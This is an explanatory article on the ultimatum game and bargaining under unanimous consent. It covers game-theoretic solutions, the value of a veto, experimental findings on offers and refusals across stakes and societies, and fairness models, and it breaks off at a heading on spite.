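# The ultimatum game and bargaining under unanimous consent

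## How does the ultimatum game work, and what is a veto worth in theory?

The ultimatum game is a model of bargaining in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and a second person accepts or refuses. If the second person accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if he refuses, both get nothing. Game theorists treat it as the simplest case of a common situation, in which people can gain only by cooperating and must settle how to divide the gain.

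For example, a builder might plan a project that will bring in 100 but need the consent of a landowner who controls the only road to the site. The builder makes one final offer, naming the landowner's share, and the landowner accepts or rejects it. If the landowner rejects it, the project earns nothing for either of them.

The 100 is the *pie*, or surplus, which the parties gain only if they agree on how to divide it. The builder is the *proposer*, who names a division, and the landowner is the *responder*, who accepts or refuses it. A party's *fallback* is what it receives if the two never agree, which here is zero for both. The responder's right to block the agreement by refusing consent is a *veto*. The proposer offers x, an amount between 0 and 100. If the responder accepts, he gets x and she keeps 100 − x. If he refuses, each gets 0. Both know the rules and the size of the pie before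 she chooses.

Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*, note that the game differs from most economic models of contracts because the pie stays the same size however the parties divide it, so only a refusal wastes anything. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, presents a variant based on what Americans call a closed rule, which some legislatures use. A committee drafts a bill, and the chamber may pass or reject it but may not amend it. If the chamber rejects the bill, the existing law stays in force, and that law need not be worth zero to anyone.

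### The standard solution

The usual analysis assumes that each player cares only about the money they receive and that the proposer knows this about the responder. Game theorists then solve the game by *backward induction*. They work out what the last mover will do in every possible position, then what the earlier mover will choose given those replies.

Suppose the smallest unit of money is 1, so the proposer has 101 possible offers, from 0 to 100. If she offers 1, the responder accepts, because he gets nothing if he refuses. He does not mind that she keeps 99, because by assumption he cares only about his own money. The same reasoning applies to any larger offer. Only an offer of 0 leaves him indifferent, since he gets nothing either way.

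That leaves him two plans. If he would accept even 0, she offers 0 and keeps 100. If he would refuse 0 but accept everything above it, she offers 1 and keeps 99. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, give the same two solutions for any number K of indivisible units, with the proposer keeping K or K − 1. If the smallest unit is 0.01 instead of 1, the responder gets only 0.01 in the second solution.

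Osborne also considers the case where the offer can be any number. The only equilibrium is then an offer of 0, which the responder accepts, though this matters little in practice. If the responder refused 0 and accepted everything above it, the proposer would have no best offer, because for any positive x he would also accept x/2, and she would keep more. An equilibrium requires her to have a best offer, so the responder must accept 0.

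The veto's value to the responder is the difference between what he gets with it and what he gets without it. Without the veto, the game becomes the *dictator game*, in which the proposer assigns the shares. A proposer who cares only about money then keeps all 100. In theory, the veto raises the responder's share from 0 to at most 1 unit of money, even though it lets him destroy all 100.

### Every division is a Nash equilibrium

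This answer depends on ruling out many other outcomes, and identifying them requires the concept of a *strategy*, a complete plan of action. The responder's strategy lists a reply to each of the 101 offers, including those the proposer never makes. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

Suppose the responder plans to accept 60 or more and refuse anything less, and the proposer plans to offer exactly 60, keeping 40. The proposer has no reason to change her plan, because she would keep less if she offered more, and he would refuse if she offered less, leaving her with nothing. The responder has no reason to change his plan either, because any other would get him the same 60 or nothing. The two plans therefore form a Nash equilibrium in which the responder gets most of the money.

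The same argument works for any offer, not just 60. Zamir (2000), in *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining*, gives the general case, in which the proposer offers some x between 0 and the whole pie and the responder refuses anything smaller. Every possible division is therefore a Nash equilibrium outcome, from 100 for the proposer to 100 for the responder. Both players getting nothing is also an equilibrium outcome, because if the responder plans to refuse everything and the proposer offers 0, neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

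Each equilibrium that favours the responder depends on a threat he never has to carry out. When the proposer offers 60, the responder loses nothing by planning to refuse 59, because she never offers it. A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player could do better given the other's actual choice, so the responder's reply to an offer she does not make need not be in his interest.

### Why subgame perfection throws the threats out

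The German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter condition in 1965. A *subgame* is what remains of a game from some point onwards, and each of the 101 possible offers starts a subgame in which only the responder has a move left. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which each player's strategy is the best available in every subgame, including those that are never reached. This rules out threats that would not be worth carrying out.

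The plan of the responder who demands 60 fails this condition. If he is offered 59, the plan has him refuse and get 0 when he could have 59. Every other plan that refuses a positive amount fails for the same reason, so only the two solutions from backward induction remain.

Osborne and Rubinstein show the same flaw in a business example. A firm that has a market to itself threatens a price war against a competitor that is thinking of entering. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 5. If it enters, each gets 2 if the incumbent tolerates it and 0 if there is a price war. "Stay out" paired with "fight any entrant" is a Nash equilibrium, because the competitor prefers 1 to 0 and the incumbent never has to carry out its threat. But once the competitor is in, the incumbent gets 2 by tolerating it and 0 by fighting, so a competitor that works this out will enter.

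According to lecture notes from UC San Diego, a plan to reject positive offers is useful only if it changes what the proposer does, and once she has made a positive offer, it never makes sense to reject it. The responder would like the proposer to believe beforehand that he would refuse 59, but once she offers it, he would rather take it.

In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein explain why they adopt the stricter condition. Suppose that one party could bind itself to hold out for 60 of the 100. The other could then do no better than hold out for the remaining 40, and they would settle on that split. The same reasoning applies to a demand for 50 or 90, so a theory that treated all such threats as credible could not predict which split they would reach. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, they doubt that people can often bind themselves in this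 way. An opponent can dismiss a threat as "mere bombast" unless carrying it out would serve the person who made it. Some parties do find ways to bind themselves, and then the analysis changes.

Güth and Kocher set out another argument that reaches nearly the same conclusion without reasoning about moves that never happen. A strategy is *weakly dominated* if some other strategy does at least as well whatever the opponent does and strictly better in at least one case. If a responder's strategy refuses an offer of 20, changing only that reply to an acceptance earns 20 more when the offer is 20 and the same in every other case, so the new strategy weakly dominates the old one. The same argument applies to every positive offer, so the responder accepts all of them. The proposer, expecting this, offers at most the smallest positive amount.

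The veto does expand the set of Nash equilibria. In the *impunity game*, another of Osborne's variants, the responder can turn down his own share, but the proposer keeps hers regardless. Offering 0 is then her best move whatever he plans, so no threat of his can support any other division, even as a Nash equilibrium. In the ultimatum game, his refusal would also take away her share, so his threat to refuse can support every other division as a Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfection then rules out nearly all of these, because he would lose his own share by refusing.

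In theory, a veto is worth almost nothing without a believable threat to use it. Yet in experiments, proposers offer far more than the minimum, and responders do turn money down. Every bargain that needs unanimous consent raises the same puzzle of whether someone who holds a veto would really use it.

The theory allows for this. Van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) stress in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* that game theory requires players to have consistent preferences over outcomes, but that its axioms don't make a player care only about his own part of the outcome. Suppose the responder would rather have nothing than take 30 while the proposer keeps 70. His threat to refuse 30 is then credible and consistent with subgame perfection. His *rejection threshold*, t, is the smallest offer he will accept. Backward induction runs as before, except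 that the proposer now offers t and keeps 100 − t. With a threshold of 40, the veto is worth 40. A responder who cares only about money is the special case in which t is 0 or 1.

A weak bargaining position can also stop a worthwhile project before bargaining begins. In the *holdup game*, also from Osborne's chapter, the responder chooses how much effort to put into enlarging the pie before he receives the ultimatum. Suppose the pie is 40 if he does nothing and 100 if he first spends 40 of his own. Spending the 40 would leave the two players 20 better off in total, but he doesn't do it because he knows he will get almost none of either pie and won't get the 40 back. A more generous division may not help. With equal shares, he would get 20 from the small pie but only 10 from the large one, after subtracting the 40 he spent.

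### When several people must consent

Many projects need more than one person's consent. Suppose the builder's site has two landowners, and the project goes ahead only if both agree. Under this *unanimity rule*, a proposal passes only if every member accepts it, so each member has a veto. The proposer now names three shares that add up to 100.

Suppose the two responders answer one after the other. If the first has accepted, the second chooses between a positive share and nothing, so he accepts. The first responder expects this, so he faces the same choice and also accepts. The proposer offers each of them 1 and keeps 98. With nine responders, she keeps 91 and each responder gets 1, even though any one of them could block the whole project.

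If the responders answer at the same moment, a responder who expects the other to refuse loses nothing by refusing too, so subgame perfection does not rule out both refusing a positive share. For example, both could plan to turn down any proposal that gives either of them less than 30, and the proposer would then do best to give them 30 each. The dominance argument rules out such plans, because accepting a positive share is never worse than refusing it and is better whenever the other responder accepts. The prediction for several responders therefore needs a slightly stronger assumption than the prediction for one.

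*Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Halko and Seppälä, 2006) compares four sets of rules for dividing 12 euros. One is the ordinary two-person game. In another, two responders compete for one share and the proposer needs only one of them to accept. The remaining two games have three shares. In one, which requires unanimity, a single refusal leaves all three players with nothing. In the other, a responder who accepts gets his share whatever the other responder does. The predicted outcome in all four games gives each responder the smallest possible amount. The Helsinki students who played the games behaved differently under different rules, and proposals came close to equal division when both responders had to consent.

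If responders really will refuse offers below some threshold, the number of people who must agree matters a great deal. Suppose a project is worth 100 and each responder will refuse anything under 40. The proposer can keep up to 60 with one responder and up to 20 with two. With three, the responders would need at least 120 between them, so the project does not happen, even though it is worth 100.

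### Choosing an offer when the threshold is unknown

A proposer seldom knows the lowest offer the responder will accept, so she can only judge how likely each offer is to succeed. Let P(x) be the chance that he accepts an offer of x. She keeps 100 − x if he accepts and nothing if he refuses, so she earns (100 − x) × P(x) on average, and she wants the offer that maximizes this amount. The chances in this table are invented.

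| Offer x | She keeps, if he accepts | Chance that he accepts | Her average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.15 | 13.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.30 | 24 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.55 | 38.5 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.90 | 54 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 50 |

Her best offer here is 40. Raising the offer from 30 to 40 costs her 10 in the 55 cases out of 100 where he would have accepted 30, an average of 5.5, but gains her 60 in 35 further cases, an average of 21. Raising it again to 50 costs an average of 9 and gains only 5. If P(x), the chance that he accepts an offer of x, rises smoothly with x, the best offer is normally the one at which these two effects balance: (100 − x) × P′(x) = P(x), where P′(x) is the rate at which P(x) rises. In the standard solution, P(x) is 1 for every positive offer.

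On these numbers, the offer that backward induction recommends is the worst in the table. A proposer who makes it has reasoned correctly from a false belief about the responder. In a session in Jerusalem, a student who understood backward induction very well did worse than anybody. Zamir reports that the student complained at the end that he had earned nothing because the other players were stupid enough to reject positive amounts, and that the experimenters should have stopped and explained the game to them.

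Experimenters can estimate P(x) from how often responders accept each offer. In the American sessions of a four-country study that Zamir ran with Alvin Roth and others, responders accepted 4 of the 15 offers of 300 out of 1,000, or 26.7%. Offering 300 therefore earned proposers an average of 700 × 0.267, or about 187. American proposers would have earned the most by offering 500.

Uncertainty also benefits responders who would accept almost any offer. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 40, so that P(x) is x/40 up to that point. The proposer's average earnings, (100 − x) × x/40, rise until x reaches 40, where acceptance is certain, so she offers 40. A responder who would have settled for 1 also gets 40, because she cannot tell him apart from one who would have refused so little.

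If two responders must both consent, and each independently accepts offers with the chances in the table, an offer of 40 to each passes with a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That leaves the proposer 20, so she earns 16.2 on average, the most she can get from any combination of offers in the table. With one responder she earned 54 on average. The project now fails 19% of the time instead of 10%, although neither responder is harder to please than the single responder was.

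### Where the game came from

The economist John Harsanyi often gets credit for describing the game first, and he deserves part of it. *On the rationality postulates underlying the theory of cooperative games* (Harsanyi 1961) applied the name "ultimatum games" to bargaining in which one player can bind himself in advance, under a heavy penalty, to insist on a stated demand. Harsanyi concluded that such a player should make the most extreme demand the rules allow, and he cited Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) for the dominance argument. The first player's power in Harsanyi's version comes from the penalty, whereas in the game that economists later tested in the laboratory it comes from the rule that there is only one offer.

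Ingolf Ståhl's *Bargaining Theory* (1972) dealt with players who take turns making offers. Binmore and colleagues name him as the first to study this procedure. He solved it by backward induction from a final round, which on its own is an ultimatum game.

The German economist Werner Güth wrote the 1976 article that Güth and Kocher describe as the first theoretical discussion of ultimatum bargaining. He was looking for strategic games that would lead to fair and efficient results. According to van Damme and colleagues, he arrived at the ultimatum game through more complicated problems of fair division, such as games in which one player divides and the other chooses. He turned to experiments partly through luck. In September 1977, his first month as a professor in Cologne, he attended a workshop whose organisers were offering money to game theorists and social psychologists willing to run experiments,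 and he received 1,000 German marks.

Two students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze, helped Werner Güth run the sessions, which van Damme and colleagues date to the autumn of 1979. The three published the results as *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (1982). Proposers asked for about two thirds of the pie on average, and responders still refused some offers.

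## What do people offer, and what do they refuse?

In experiments, proposers usually offer 40% to 50% of the money. Responders accept nearly all such offers, but they refuse small ones so often that proposers seldom earn more by making them. The pattern appeared in the first experiment, and researchers have since looked for it with sums as large as a year's income and among people as different as American students and Tanzanian foragers.

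### The first experiment

In the bargaining experiments of the 1970s, participants usually sat face to face and talked freely, so a player might do well because the other found him attractive or already knew him. Güth wanted to avoid this and to start from the simplest available model of bargaining, as Güth and Kocher recall. He also knew of experiments in which people who alone decided how to divide a reward often shared it fairly, and he wondered whether they would still do so in a game that involved some strategy.

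In the experiment that Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published in 1982, 21 pairs divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered 37% on average, and the most common offer was half, which 7 of the 21 made. A week later, when the players knew the game, the average offer fell to 32% and only 2 proposers offered half. Responders refused 5 of the 21 offers that week, according to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*.

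Neither proposers nor responders followed the standard solution, but some responders may have refused because the sums were small. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004) note in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* that one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4, which is a cheap way to express annoyance. This suspicion led economists to run the game with much larger sums.

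The 1982 article contains a second experiment, which Güth and Kocher say hardly anyone mentions. The proposer sorted coloured chips of different values into two bundles, and the responder chose one. Some equal splits wasted money and others did not, so the experimenters could see whether players cared about the total as well as about equality.

### The usual pattern

A meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues combined 75 results from 37 papers, covering 25 countries. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the pie and responders refused 16.2% of offers. The median pie was only 10 US dollars, and 28 of the 75 results came from the United States.

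Refusal rates varied much more between studies than offers did, although average offers also varied widely. Proposers among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered 26% on average, and a group in Japan offered 51%.

According to Güth and Kocher, an equal split is consistently the most common offer, and responders almost always accept offers of 40% to 50%. The acceptance rate falls as offers shrink and approaches zero quite quickly below 20%. A few responders also reject offers of more than half.

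Refusal rates also appear to depend on how experimenters ask for the responder's decision. In the ordinary version, the responder hears an offer and replies to it. In the *strategy method*, he states in advance which offers he would accept, and the experimenter applies his answer to the actual offer. This gives researchers his reply to offers that nobody makes. Oosterbeek and colleagues found refusal rates about 13 percentage points higher in studies that used the strategy method, so rates from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable.

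They also found that increasing the whole pie by 48% reduced refusals by as much as raising the responder's share by one percentage point. For example, if the pie is 10 and the offer is 4, raising the offer to 4.10 would reduce refusals as much as enlarging the pie to 14.80 and offering the same 40%, or 5.92. An extra 0.10 that raises the responder's share would therefore have as much effect as an extra 1.92 that leaves it unchanged. Responders seem to judge an offer mainly by their share of the pie.

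Equal splits are less common when players have reason to think that one of them deserves more. In the usual experiment, the experimenter gives the players the money, and neither has a special claim to it. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which players instead bid at auction for the two roles. The proposer's role sold for about twice as much as the responder's, and proposers then offered about a third of the pie and hardly ever an equal split.

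### Do larger sums change behaviour?

A responder who gives up one mark to punish a stingy proposer might not give up a week's wages. Slonim and Roth tested this in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games* (1998). They ran the experiment in the Slovak Republic, where low wages let them offer large incentives. Pairs bargained over 60, 300 or 1,500 Slovak crowns, or roughly 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours of wages. Each participant played ten games in the same role, each with a different anonymous partner.

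Responders refused less often when the pie was larger. Among offers of less than half, they refused 25.6% (40 of 156) when the pie was 60 crowns, 16.0% (38 of 237) when it was 300 and 13.6% (21 of 155) when it was 1,500. The drop was steeper among offers between 35% and 39.5%, where responders refused 11 of 27 with the smallest pie, 3 of 31 with the middle one and none of 13 with the largest.

Even with 1,500 crowns at stake, three responders each turned down a 40% offer, worth 600 crowns or about 25 hours of wages. Responders at that level also refused 9 of the 16 offers between 20% and 24.5%.

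Earlier experiments had mostly found no effect of stakes. Slonim and Roth cite a 1995 paper in which Lisa Cameron raised the pie in Indonesia from 5,000 to 200,000 rupiah and saw no difference in the behaviour of proposers or responders. But Oosterbeek and colleagues list the version published in 1999 among the studies in which refusals fell as the pie grew.

Slonim and Roth suspected that experiments with one game per person were too small to detect the effect of higher stakes on refusals. In the first round of their own experiment, responders refused 3 of 14 low offers at 60 crowns, 1 of 20 at 300 and 4 of 15 at 1,500, which shows no trend. They then simulated 500 experiments in which higher stakes did reduce refusals. Tests using only the first round detected this less than one time in twenty, while tests using all ten rounds always detected the difference between the smallest and largest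 stakes.

Experimenters cannot easily learn whether people would refuse a low share of a large sum, because proposers seldom offer one. More than three quarters of the Slovak offers were at least 40%, and responders rarely refuse offers that high, whatever the size of the pie.

Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, designed the game to encourage low offers. They ran it in villages in north-east India with pies of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, or about 0.41 to 410 dollars. According to a teaching outline, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), the largest pie was roughly a year's income and the second largest about a month's. Responders refused more than a quarter of the offers when the pie was 2,000 rupees and 1 of 24 when it was 20,000.

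As the pie grew, proposers in India offered more money but a smaller percentage. Elsewhere, the size of the pie has made little difference to the percentage offered. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies of the two games with 3,233 participants. In the ultimatum game, average offers with large and small stakes differed by only 0.02 standard deviations. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that offers fell by less than 6 percentage points between the smallest pie in their data, worth 0.0034% of a country's annual income per person, and the largest, worth 17.6%.

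These results are compatible because responders and proposers face different decisions. A responder knows how much money he would lose by refusing, so he refuses a given share less often when the pie is large. A proposer has to guess whether he will accept. A larger pie makes a low offer more likely to succeed, but it also raises what she loses if he refuses, so a proposer who dislikes risk may still offer close to half. In a single game, she also cannot learn that responders have become less demanding. Larney and colleagues measured only offers, so their result does not contradict the fall in refusals in India and Slovakia. The Indian proposers may have behaved differently from others because the design pushed them towards low offers.

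### Which offer earns a proposer the most?

The Slovak data are detailed enough to answer this for each size of pie. The table gives the proposer's average earnings, (100 − x) × P(x), as before but with real acceptance rates. It uses the middle of each range, so an offer between 40% and 44.5% counts as 42.25% and leaves the proposer 57.75%. For equal splits, it uses the acceptance rate for all offers of half or more.

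| Offer (% of pie) | Average earnings with 60 crowns | With 300 crowns | With 1,500 crowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.4 (99% accepted) | 48.9 (98%) | 49.5 (99%) |
| 45 to 49.5 | 47.7 (90%) | 49.9 (95%) | 52.8 (100%) |
| 40 to 44.5 | 44.0 (76%) | 50.5 (88%) | 54.9 (95%) |
| 35 to 39.5 | 37.2 (59%) | 56.7 (90%) | 62.8 (100%) |

With 60 crowns at stake, proposers earned the most by offering an equal split, averaging 49.4% of the pie. Those who offered between 35% and 39.5% kept more when responders accepted, but responders refused so often that these proposers averaged only 37.2%. With the two larger pies, offers in that range earned proposers more than any others in the table.

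Offers below 35% earned proposers less on average at every stake. With 60 crowns, responders accepted only 8 of 18 such offers, so proposers would have averaged less than 45% of the pie even if they had kept all of it whenever responders accepted. With 1,500 crowns, responders accepted 29 of 46, and proposers would have had to keep more than 99% of the pie in accepted offers to match the 62.8% in the table. An offer of 34% may well have done better than the group's average, because many of the offers were far lower.

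Some of these rates rest on few offers. The 100% acceptance in the bottom right of the table comes from 13 offers, and a single refusal would have cut average earnings there from 62.8% to 57.9%. Slonim and Roth also fitted a smooth curve to all the refusals, which reduces the effect of chance. According to the curve, responders would refuse an offer of 25% in 77.8% of cases with the smallest pie and 33.4% with the largest. For an offer of 45%, the figures are 9.4% and 1.5%. A proposer who lowered her offer from 45% to 25% would therefore reduce her average earnings from 49.8% to 16.7% of the pie with 60 crowns at stake, but only from 54.2% to 50.0% with 1,500.

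The American proposers in Zamir's four-country study would also have earned the most by offering half. Güth and Kocher conclude from the wider literature that the best offer is either an equal split or about 40%. The usual offers are therefore close to what a purely selfish proposer would choose if she knew how responders behave, so we cannot tell from generous offers alone how much proposers care about the other person.

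### What players learn from repeating the game

Refusals don't seem to come from confusion, since they don't become rarer as people play more. In Slovakia, responders' likelihood of refusing a given share did not change over the ten games. Oosterbeek and colleagues also found no relation between experience and refusal rates across the studies they analyzed.

Proposers changed their offers over repeated games when the pie was larger. In the first game, they offered similar shares of all three pies, averaging 45.1% of 60 crowns, 46.0% of 300 and 42.3% of 1,500. Over the next nine games, offers showed no clear trend with 60 crowns at stake but fell with 300. With 1,500, offers fell among proposers who had begun by offering at least 35%, but a few who had begun lower raised theirs, so the average showed much less of the decline.

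This is roughly what the earnings in the table suggest, since offering less than half lost money with the smallest pie and gained money with the larger ones. Slonim and Roth tested the explanation with a simple model of learning. Each simulated player begins with some tendency to make each possible offer. Whenever an offer earns money, the model adds the amount to that offer's tendency, so the player makes profitable offers more often. They ran the simulation 5,000 times for each condition, then paired the simulated proposers with responders from other conditions. Every group of proposers learned to offer less to responders who behaved like those in the two high-stakes conditions, and more to responders who behaved like those with 60 crowns. The direction of learning therefore depended on how often the responders refused, not on what the proposers had offered at the start.

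Experience does not reliably bring players to the standard solution. Proposers learn how low an offer the responders around them will accept, and this minimum differs between groups.

### Countries and small societies

In a study published in 1991, Roth, Zamir and two colleagues ran the ultimatum game in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. Oosterbeek and colleagues report that proposers offered more in the United States and Yugoslavia than in Japan, and more in Japan than in Israel. Players in all four cities behaved alike in a market game with competing bidders, so Roth and his colleagues concluded that differences in language, currency or experimenter had not caused the gap in the ultimatum game. Slonim and Roth add that the four groups played most alike at the start and diverged as they gained experience.

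These differences may not be cultural, since one city may not represent a country. Other researchers compared students in Pennsylvania and Tokyo and found the opposite order, with higher offers in Japan. A comparison of Vienna and Kyoto found no difference. When Oosterbeek and colleagues grouped their 75 results by region, offers did not differ significantly between regions, but refusal rates did. Asian responders refused more often than Americans, and responders in the eastern United States refused more often than those in the west.

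They then looked for national traits that might explain such differences. Individualism, trust, attitudes to competition, income per person and income inequality had no clear connection with either offers or refusals. But proposers offered less in countries where surveys found more respect for authority, although responders there were no more willing to accept a given share.

A much larger set of games comes from economics classes around the world, whose students have played more than 10,000 rounds of the ultimatum game on the teaching platform MobLab. Average offers ranged from 25–30% in Spain to 36–37% in Canada and parts of the United States, while responders in different places replied to a given offer in much the same way. However, the Spanish students were all taking game theory, and students in game theory classes made lower offers in general. Few of the classes played for real money.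 The large sample shows, as small experiments cannot, that responders treat an exactly equal split differently from a slightly lower offer. In single games, the acceptance rate at 50% was about 16 percentage points above the trend for offers just below it. Responders took 7.1 seconds on average to answer an offer of 50%, but 10.7 seconds to answer an offer of 49%.

Students in different countries may have a lot in common, so anthropologists took the game to people who live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming. Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported results from 15 such societies in 2001. Offers varied much more than they did among students, and they were higher where people relied more on markets in their daily lives. Critics pointed out that the procedure had differed from place to place, and that responders had refused too few offers to show how low an offer they would have accepted.

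The researchers went back and used a common script and a pie worth about a day's wage in each place, and they recruited adults at random. Each responder said in advance whether he would accept each possible offer, from nothing to the whole pie in steps of 10%. *Homo Aequalis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) presents the results from 15 societies, which include American students and residents of rural Missouri. The table covers eight of these societies.

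| Society | Average offer (%) | Average lowest offer that responders would accept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maragoli, farmers in Kenya | 25 | 30 |
| Hadza, foragers in Tanzania | 26 | 25 |
| Tsimane, farmers and foragers in Bolivia | 27 | 7 |
| Samburu, herders in Kenya | 35 | 6 |
| Gusii, farmers in Kenya | 40 | 38 |
| Students at Emory University, United States | 41 | 21 |
| Accra, wage workers in Ghana | 44 | 13 |
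| Sursurunga, farmers in Papua New Guinea | 51 | 37 |
| All 15 societies | 39 | 18 |

The average offer across all 15 societies, 39%, is close to the 40.4% in the meta-analysis, but the societies differ widely. Gusii proposers offered just enough for the average responder to accept. Samburu responders demanded almost nothing, which is close to the standard prediction, yet Samburu proposers offered them 35%. The average Maragoli offer was below what the average Maragoli responder would accept. Fear of refusal cannot explain all of these offers, because proposers in the same societies gave away 37% on average even when the other player had no veto.

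Responders in nine of the societies also refused some offers for being too high. The Sursurunga did this most, and the highest offer they would accept averaged 83%. Most societies had about 30 responders, so one or two unusual people can shift an average noticeably, but responders refused very generous offers in too many societies for this to be an accident.

### Dividing a loss

People who need each other's consent often have to share a cost, such as a budget cut or the cleanup of a shared site. Experimenters can present the ultimatum game as a division of losses without changing the possible payoffs. Each player starts with 10, and the two must divide a loss of 10. If the proposer assigns 6 of the loss to the responder and he accepts, he finishes with 4 and she with 6. If he refuses, each loses 10 and finishes with nothing. The payoffs are the same as when she offers him 4 out of 10 in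 the ordinary game.

*Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) combined 33 studies with 6,951 observations. Responders demanded significantly more when dividing a loss than when dividing a gain. Proposers also treated responders more fairly when dividing a loss, but this difference was significant only after adjusting for how the experiments were run. Some studies replaced money with waiting time or electric shocks, and players divided these in much the same proportions. A veto thus seems to be worth somewhat more when players are dividing a loss than when they are dividing an equivalent gain.

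## Why do people refuse money?

Experimenters can tell a generous proposer from one who fears refusal by removing the responder's veto. In *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments* (1994), Robert Forsythe and colleagues compared the ultimatum game with the dictator game, which has no veto. Dictators gave much less than proposers offered, although many still gave something. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, cite reviews in which dictators gave 28.35% of the pie on average, about two thirds of the 41.5% that proposers offered in the ultimatum game.

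Results from the impunity game, in which a refusal costs only the responder, are similar. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025), in *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*, had American online workers divide 10 cents. In their impunity game, the proposer never learned of a refusal, so she could not fear embarrassment either. Proposers offered 3.81 cents on average, against 4.82 in the ultimatum game. Exactly half was offered by 84% of proposers in the ultimatum game and 61% in the impunity game, so about 23 in every 100 seem to have offered half only because the responder could hurt them. An even split of 10 cents costs the proposer little, but offers were also almost as high without a veto in the 15-society study, where a day's wage was at stake.

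Refusals are harder to explain, since in a single anonymous game they bring the responder nothing in return.

### Disliking unequal outcomes

One explanation is that people care about how their payoff compares with the other person's. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A theory of fairness, competition and cooperation*, turned this into a formula. If a player receives x and the other player receives y, his utility is

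U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The number α measures how much he dislikes being behind, and β how much he dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α, so he dislikes being behind at least as much as being ahead. A player with α = β = 0 cares only about money.

Suppose the proposer offers a share s of the pie, below one half. If the responder accepts, he gets s and she gets 1 − s, which puts him behind by 1 − 2s. His utility is s − α(1 − 2s). If he refuses, both get nothing and his utility is 0. He therefore accepts when s ≥ α(1 − 2s), which rearranges to

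s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

With α = 0.5, he refuses anything under 25%, and with α = 3, anything under about 43%. The threshold approaches one half as α grows but never reaches it. By refusing 25 out of 100, he gives up 25 to take 75 from her, so a person with α = 0.5 will pay 1 to reduce the other's payoff by 3.

This formula accounts for much of what happens in the laboratory. It allows responders to differ and predicts that refusals become rarer as offers approach half. A proposer who dislikes being ahead strongly enough (β above 0.5) offers half by choice, and a more selfish one offers whatever she expects the responder to accept.

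Fehr and Schmidt's model also makes some predictions that fail. Its threshold for refusal is a share that doesn't depend on the size of the pie, so a responder should refuse 20% of a year's income as readily as 20% of a day's wage, but the Indian villagers did not. He should never refuse more than half, because his utility from such an offer is always positive, yet responders in nine of the small societies did. Dictators should give either nothing or half, but many give something in between. Fehr and Schmidt chose straight-line preferences to keep the model simple, and they acknowledge that some dictators don't fit them. A curved version could fix the predictions about dictators and the size of the pie, but the refusals of generous offers need another explanation.

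*ERC* (Bolton and Ockenfels, 2000) presents a rival model in which a player also cares about both his own money and his relative standing, but compares his share with the average instead of with each other player's share. This hardly matters with two players. With three, suppose a pie of 90 is split 30, 60 and 0. The player with 30 has exactly the average, so he is content in Bolton and Ockenfels's model. In Fehr and Schmidt's, he minds being 30 behind one player and may also mind being 30 ahead of the other.

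Charness and Rabin doubt that people care so much about gaps between payoffs. Participants in their experiments were more willing to sacrifice money to raise everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest, than to make payoffs more equal. Someone with those priorities would never reject an offer because of how it divided the money, since rejection leaves both players with nothing. To explain rejections, Charness and Rabin add that people stop being kind to those who are unkind and sometimes punish them.

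### Judging the proposer's intentions

If responders care only about who gets what, it shouldn't matter how an offer came about. Sally Blount tested this in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995). Some responders believed that another participant, who would keep the rest, had chosen the offer, and others believed that a chance device had produced it. On average, the lowest offer responders would accept was nearly 3 dollars out of 10 from the participant and a little over 1 dollar from the chance device.

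In *On the Nature of Fair Behaviour*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) kept a human proposer and varied the other offer she could make. In each of the four games, she could propose either 8 for herself and 2 for the responder, or one alternative.

| Her alternative (her share, his share) | Responders who refused 8–2 |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | about 44% |
| 2–8 | about 27% |
| 8–2 (no real choice) | about 18% |
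| 10–0 | about 9% |

The responder chooses between 2 and nothing in every row, so a model based only on outcomes predicts the same refusal rate in all four games. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a person refuses 2 out of 10 if his α is above one third. The refusal rates would then imply that 44% of people have such an α in the first game and 9% in the last.

Outcomes still matter, because nearly a fifth of responders refused 8–2 even when the proposer had no choice and so could not be blamed for it. The proposer's bad intentions seem to account for most of the additional refusals in the first game.

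Fehr and Schmidt accepted that intentions matter. They left them out because an earlier model by Matthew Rabin, in which people reward kind intentions and punish hostile ones, required a more difficult kind of game theory and covered only certain two-person games. Because their model omits intentions, an α estimated from ordinary ultimatum games includes some resentment of the proposer. It can predict behaviour in similar games, but its predictions will be misleading when the proposer has fewer or different options.

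### Spite

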